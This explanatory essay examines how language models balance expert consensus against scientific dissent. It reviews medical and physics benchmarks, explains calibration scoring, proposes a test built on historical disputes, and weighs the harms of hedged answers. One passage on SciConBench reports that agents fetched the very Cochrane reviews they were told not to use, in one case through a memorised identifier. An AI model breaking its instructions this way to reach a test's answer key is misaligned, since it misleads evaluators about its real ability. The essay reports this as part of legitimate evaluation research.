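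Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always behave as they intend. OpenAI reported that its newer models followed the Model Spec better than older ones but still had considerable room to improve. Both statements concern behavior in general, including on topics such as privacy and self-harm, so they are little evidence of how the models handle science in particular.

Askell and colleagues also want Claude to avoid making people's views more uniform, since it talks to so many of them. In Parikh's tree-naming test, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 were among the six most conformist of the 105 models, although the later Sonnet 5.5 gave more unusual answers. This is a very limited test of that aim, because a model could say "oak" every time and still explain a scientific dispute fairly.

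Grok's behaviour doesn't match its instructions closely either. Its answers on climate change and vaccines are mostly mainstream, despite the instruction to be sceptical. It gave Dessler a falsely balanced reply in the same month as the May instructions, but those instructions were for replies on X and may not have applied to that conversation.

In experiments, written instructions, such as telling models to ignore prestige, have had real but limited effects. They can also backfire. An instruction not to defer to experts could make a model better at spotting an outdated guideline but worse at accepting a sound one, a tradeoff similar to the one Hussain and Nielbo found when they tested instructions to resist peer pressure.

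Outsiders can test the effect of instructions like xAI's fairly easily by asking the same model the same questions with and without a particular line. The effect of one sentence in a training document is much harder to measure. Anthropic would have to train two otherwise identical models, one without the sentence about official bodies, and compare their answers to questions those bodies got right and questions those bodies got wrong.

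## What a calibrated answer would be and how to measure it

Most tests of how well models handle science use experts' answers as the answer key, so their scores don't distinguish judgement from deference. Suppose experts are right about 90 of 100 claims. A model that repeats their verdicts scores 100. A model that weighs the evidence itself, agrees with the experts on those 90 and catches five of their ten mistakes scores only 95, even though it is right about 95 claims and the first model is right about 90. If the experts were right about all 100, both models could score 100.

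### Benchmarks built on expert reviews

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz et al., 2026) introduces SciConBench, a benchmark built from 9,214 Cochrane reviews. An AI agent gets a review's question, searches the web and writes a paragraph-long conclusion. Other models then split the agent's conclusion and the reviewers' into single facts. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, with a deduction for contradictions, and recall is the share of the reviewers' facts that the agent covers. The F1 score combines the two, with a maximum of 1. The best of the first eight systems scored 0.337, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411.

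Agents often looked up the Cochrane review itself, even when told not to. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fetched one using an identifier it had memorised. Looking up the review doesn't show whether an agent can reach a conclusion from the studies, though it would usually be the best way to help a patient. Jung and colleagues therefore blocked the reviews and search results published after them, which cut the score of OpenAI's o3-deep-research from 0.508 to 0.337. SciConBench also adds new reviews every month, which models can't have learned in training.

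With these safeguards, the benchmark is a good test of whether an agent can find studies and report what they show with the right amount of certainty. Agents often fail at this. In 18 of the 20 records that Jung and colleagues examined, the agent made mistakes when combining the evidence, for example by overstating very uncertain findings.

But an agent loses marks for any departure from the review, including a correct one, and its precision also falls when it states a true fact that the review leaves out. The marking is uncertain too, since two doctors agreed only 69% of the time when they judged whether a review supported, contradicted or didn't support a fact. Half of the answers from OpenEvidence, a chatbot for doctors, contradicted the review somewhere, but that doesn't mean half contained a false statement.

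*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) tests models that are given the studies the reviewers used, so they don't have to search for them. Its benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. The models have to say whether a treatment makes an outcome higher, lower or no different, whether its effect is uncertain, or whether there is too little data. DeepSeek V3, the best of 25 models, matched the reviewers 62.4% of the time. Clinicians working under time limits did better, but scored below 75%.

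Models did worst when the reviewers had called an effect uncertain, because the models tended to choose a definite answer. Deference to the reviewers can't explain this, although the models may have deferred to the individual studies. MedEvidence is therefore useful for finding overconfidence about weak evidence.

Polzak and colleagues also report that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the studies agreed with the review and 41% when none did. They conclude that models lack scepticism. But they measured agreement by having DeepSeek V3 answer the question from each study alone, and they counted a study as disagreeing whenever the model got the answer wrong, so the method itself produces some of the gap.

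### When there is no consensus to match

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, and some do so at temperatures too high for the standard theory to explain. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what physicists believe about the cause. They selected about 18,000 of the most cited papers on superconductivity since 1950 and had GPT-5 mini score how strongly each one supported nine possible mechanisms. Of these papers, 5,446 supported at least one mechanism.

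The scores changed little when Cheng and colleagues reworded the prompts, and somewhat more when they switched models. The method is therefore fairly consistent, but its estimate of opinion depends on how much weight each paper gets. For example, when they gave more weight to highly cited papers and newer methods, support for one proposed mechanism in copper-based superconductors rose. Citations partly measure attention, and people also cite papers to disagree with them.

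Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a claim's frequency in the literature doesn't establish that it's true, and that even they find it hard to agree fully, so a model has no expert verdict to match on this question. A good answer would divide its probability among several mechanisms, and only later evidence could show whether it had divided the probability well.

### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how close a set of probabilities came to what turned out to be true. For each claim, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the claim was true or 0 if it was false, and square the result. The score is the average over all N claims:

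Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose three models assign probabilities to 100 consensus claims, of which 90 hold up. The first assigns 100% to every claim, and the second assigns 90% to every claim. The third assigns 95% to the 80 claims with stronger evidence, of which 76 hold up, and 70% to the 20 with weaker evidence, of which 14 hold up.

| Model | Calculation | Brier score |
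|---|---|---|
| Always says 100% | (90 × 0² + 10 × 1²) / 100 | 0.10 |
| Always says 90% | (90 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9²) / 100 | 0.09 |
| Says 95% or 70% | (76 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.95² + 14 × 0.3² + 6 × 0.7²) / 100 | 0.08 |

The last two models are both perfectly calibrated, but the one that assigns 95% or 70% scores better because its confidence separates stronger claims from weaker ones. A measure of calibration alone would miss this difference. In *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, GPT-4o ranked first on one such measure because its confidence and accuracy, neither of which varied, happened to match.

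A model can't improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating. If a claim has a chance q of being true and the model says p, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model's answer, and the second is zero only when p equals q. An answer of 100% when the right figure is 90% adds 0.1², or 0.01, which is the difference between the first two rows of the table.

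Detecting gaps this small takes many claims. The gap between always saying 100% and always saying 90% reaches twice its standard error (the typical size of chance variation) only after about 150 independent claims. The gap between always saying 90% and separating the claims takes about 300.

### Using experiments as the answer key

A test can avoid relying on expert opinion by scoring models against measurements. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested models this way on about 96,000 biological hypotheses, for example that a drug increases the activity of a gene in a type of cancer cell. For each hypothesis, they showed models up to 16 related results one at a time and asked after each result how likely the hypothesis was. The correct answer came from an experiment the models hadn't seen.

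Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were fairly good at ranking true hypotheses above false ones. But their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get, mainly because their probabilities were too low. Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model to minimise its Brier score, and the best version reached 0.177.

The low probabilities may have been more sensible than they look, because Igoe and colleagues balanced the test so that half of the hypotheses were true, unlike in the original data. A test in which half of the dissenters were right would likewise make a sensible model look far too deferential.

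They also measured how well models respond to evidence. If a result makes a model raise its odds on a hypothesis tenfold, the odds that such hypotheses are true should also be ten times higher. They summarised this as a slope, which is 1 when the updates are the right size, below 1 when the model overreacts, and above 1 when it underreacts. The models generally overreacted. Because the slope doesn't depend on the model's starting probability, it could help separate excessive trust in textbooks from a failure to respond to new evidence.

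### Designing the missing test

A test of deference would have to use real scientific disputes as they stood on a particular date. Researchers could list the claims that textbooks and guidelines treated as accepted in, say, 1985, find the published challenges to them, and only then look up how each dispute ended. A sample of famous dissenters would include far too many who turned out to be right.

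Correct dissents are so rare that a random sample would need thousands of disputes to include enough of them. Researchers could limit the test to dissents backed by original data published in a good journal. Perhaps 5% of those are vindicated, though this is a guess. If so, 200 such disputes would include about ten vindicated dissents and 190 failed ones.

For each dispute, the model would get a file of the evidence on both sides and nothing published after the chosen date. It would then give a probability that the dissenting claim is true. Researchers could make several versions of each file to see what affects the answer:

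| Change to the file | How a calibrated model would respond |
|---|---|
| Add how many specialists reject the claim | Move as far as the record of similar majorities justifies |
| Add a strong new study | Move by the study's likelihood ratio |
| Add a second report of the same study | Hardly move |
| Add a user who insists, without evidence | Hardly move |

The most informative dates fall after good evidence is published but before official advice changes. For ulcers, a file could end in December 1993, after the Austrian trial of antibiotics but before the National Institutes of Health panel recommended them.

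Today's experts will usually decide how each dispute ended, so a dissenter who is right but still rejected would count as wrong. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing disputes settled by a decisive measurement, such as whether the continents move.

### Keeping the outcome out

One way a model can gain hindsight is through the evidence file. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) asked models to predict results for new uses of drug targets. Searching today's evidence improved every model's score, mostly because the search found the trial whose result the model was supposed to predict. With only earlier evidence, the models did about as well as a simple forecast based on past trials.

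Removing later evidence can also leave too little to judge by. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), models scored 6.3 points higher when they could see later evidence, but hindsight accounted for at most 3.1 of those points. The study found no dated earlier evidence for 54% of the claims. The quality of the earlier evidence matters too. *Hindcast* (2026) gave models only Reddit posts written before a chosen date, which improved most models' forecasts but made them worse where the posts were just speculation. The files for a test of scientific disputes should therefore contain the original papers, which would take a lot of work to collect.

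A model's memory is harder to control for. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) asked a small OpenAI model which of two theories reinterpreted the existing evidence, using three historical episodes and two invented ones. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% with replacement names, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy on quasicrystals versus twinning fell from 100% to 50%. It still got relativity right every time, probably because it recognised the formula.

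The researchers conclude that the model behaved as if it were remembering the answers. But replacing the names also lowered its accuracy on the invented episodes, from 83% to 25%, and it can't have remembered those. The change must have made the problems harder in some other way, perhaps by removing clues that any reader would need.

Checking a model's answers for knowledge from after the cutoff is useful but will miss a lot. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) counts an answer as leaked only if it uses a name that first appeared after the cutoff. This avoids false alarms, but a model could describe plate tectonics without naming it. When asked for open questions in astronomy, a model in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) phrased them much as later papers would, which suggests it had learned from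 those papers.

Vintage models are weak and open disputes can take decades to settle, so a practical version of the test would use recent disputes settled after a model's training ended, and compare the results with those from older disputes in which the names have been replaced.

### What the results would show

The table shows how four models would score on 200 disputes if the dissenters were right in ten of them. The log score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what turned out to be true. Lower is again better.

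| Model | Probability given to the dissents | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too deferential | 1% for all | 0.0491 | 0.240 |
| Too credulous | 40% for all | 0.1700 | 0.531 |
| Knows only the overall rate | 5% for all | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| Weighs the evidence | 30% for 20 dissents (6 right), 2% for the other 180 (4 right) | 0.0406 | 0.157 |

The deferential model gives the dissenters a fifth of the chance it should, but its Brier score is only 3% worse than that of the model that uses the overall rate. Its log score is 21% worse. A researcher who used only the Brier score could easily miss excess deference.

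If the model's 1% estimate were correct, about two of the 200 dissents should have been vindicated. Ten would be very unlikely by chance and would suggest that the model defers too much. Another sign would be that the model responds less to evidence against the consensus than to equally strong evidence for it.

A credulous model, by contrast, would give dissenting claims a 40% chance of being right when only 5% were, and it would overreact to the dissenters' evidence. Siding with Marshall and Warren would not show good judgment if the model had found Rosenow's claim about streptococci just as convincing.

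Since a model can make both errors, researchers should separately score its answers before and after a user objects.

### Two answers about dark matter

Suppose a user asks whether dark matter exists or whether the theory of gravity is wrong. A deferential answer might be:

> Dark matter exists. Astronomers agree that it makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. A few researchers have proposed changing the law of gravity instead, but the scientific community has rejected their theories.

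A calibrated answer might be:

> Dark matter very probably exists (about 95%). Visible matter and the standard law of gravity almost certainly can't explain how galaxies move. Unseen matter is the best explanation, mainly because it also accounts for the pattern in the oldest light in the universe. The main rival, MOND, changes how gravity works at very low accelerations. It correctly predicts the rotation of many galaxies from their visible matter alone, but it still needs unseen mass in clusters of galaxies. Nobody has conclusively detected a dark matter particle, so claims about what dark matter is made of are much less certain.

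Both answers favour dark matter. The deferential one supports this only by citing what astronomers believe, and its only point about a rival theory is who has rejected it. The calibrated one separates the observation that something is missing from the explanation for it, and from guesses about what dark matter is made of. This is useful because observations tend to hold up even when the explanations for them change.

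The 95% is only an illustration, and many astronomers would go higher. No single answer can show whether the figure is calibrated, but follow-up questions can show whether the model adjusts it sensibly. The figure shouldn't change if the user just says that dark matter sounds made up, but it should move a little if the user brings data on one galaxy. For example, *Null Controls* fitted dark matter and MOND to the galaxy NGC 3198, and dark matter fitted far better (1.22 against 9.21, where about 1 is a good fit). But dark matter models can adjust more to each galaxy, and MOND does better on many other galaxies.

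### Whether calibrated answers would do harm

The calibrated answer includes several sentences on MOND, so some readers may conclude that astronomers are evenly divided. Presenting the theories as equals would be false balance and badly calibrated, because it would imply a probability of about 50%. If a user asks whether HIV causes AIDS, a calibrated answer would be a plain yes, with no mention of Duesberg unless the user asks about him. In less certain cases, developers should test what readers believe after reading an answer, because a correct percentage doesn't help people who forget it.

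Some users will also quote the remaining doubt out of context. A tobacco company could have used an answer that put the chance that smoking causes cancer at 95% when the evidence justified 99.9%. That is a good reason to avoid needless hedging, but overstating a claim can help such users too. The WHO announced as a fact that COVID-19 was not airborne, and its critics could cite that error for years.

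The most serious worry is that someone will act on a dissent that is wrong. But a model can take a dissent seriously and still advise against acting on it. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that decisions under such uncertainty require values as well as knowledge. If acting on a dissent gains B when it is right and costs C when it is wrong, acting is worthwhile only if its probability is above

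C / (B + C)

Suppose a patient wants to stop taking HIV drugs because a dissenter says the virus is harmless. Assume the harm of stopping if the dissenter is wrong is 100 times the benefit if the dissenter is right. Stopping would then make sense only if the dissenter had at least about a 99% chance of being right. Even a model that put that chance at 20%, which is absurdly high, should tell the patient to keep taking the drugs.

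The same rule can favour acting on a view that experts reject. In March 2020, the WHO denied that COVID-19 was airborne. A model that gave airborne spread a 30% chance could still have advised people to open their windows. If fresh air would do 20 times as much good in an airborne outbreak as a cold room would do harm, that advice would make sense at any probability of airborne spread above about 5%.

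This doesn't remove the danger, because some people will remember the doubt and ignore the advice. When a mistake could be fatal, a model should give the advice first and may have no reason to mention a very small doubt. If someone asks for a probability, it still shouldn't give a false one.

Current benchmarks measure little of this. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't measure whether an error would change a decision. Researchers could test how models handle stakes by giving a model the same dispute with different stakes. Its advice should change while its probability estimate stays the same. If the model becomes more certain as the stakes rise, its probabilities steer people toward a particular choice and are useless to anyone with a different decision to make.
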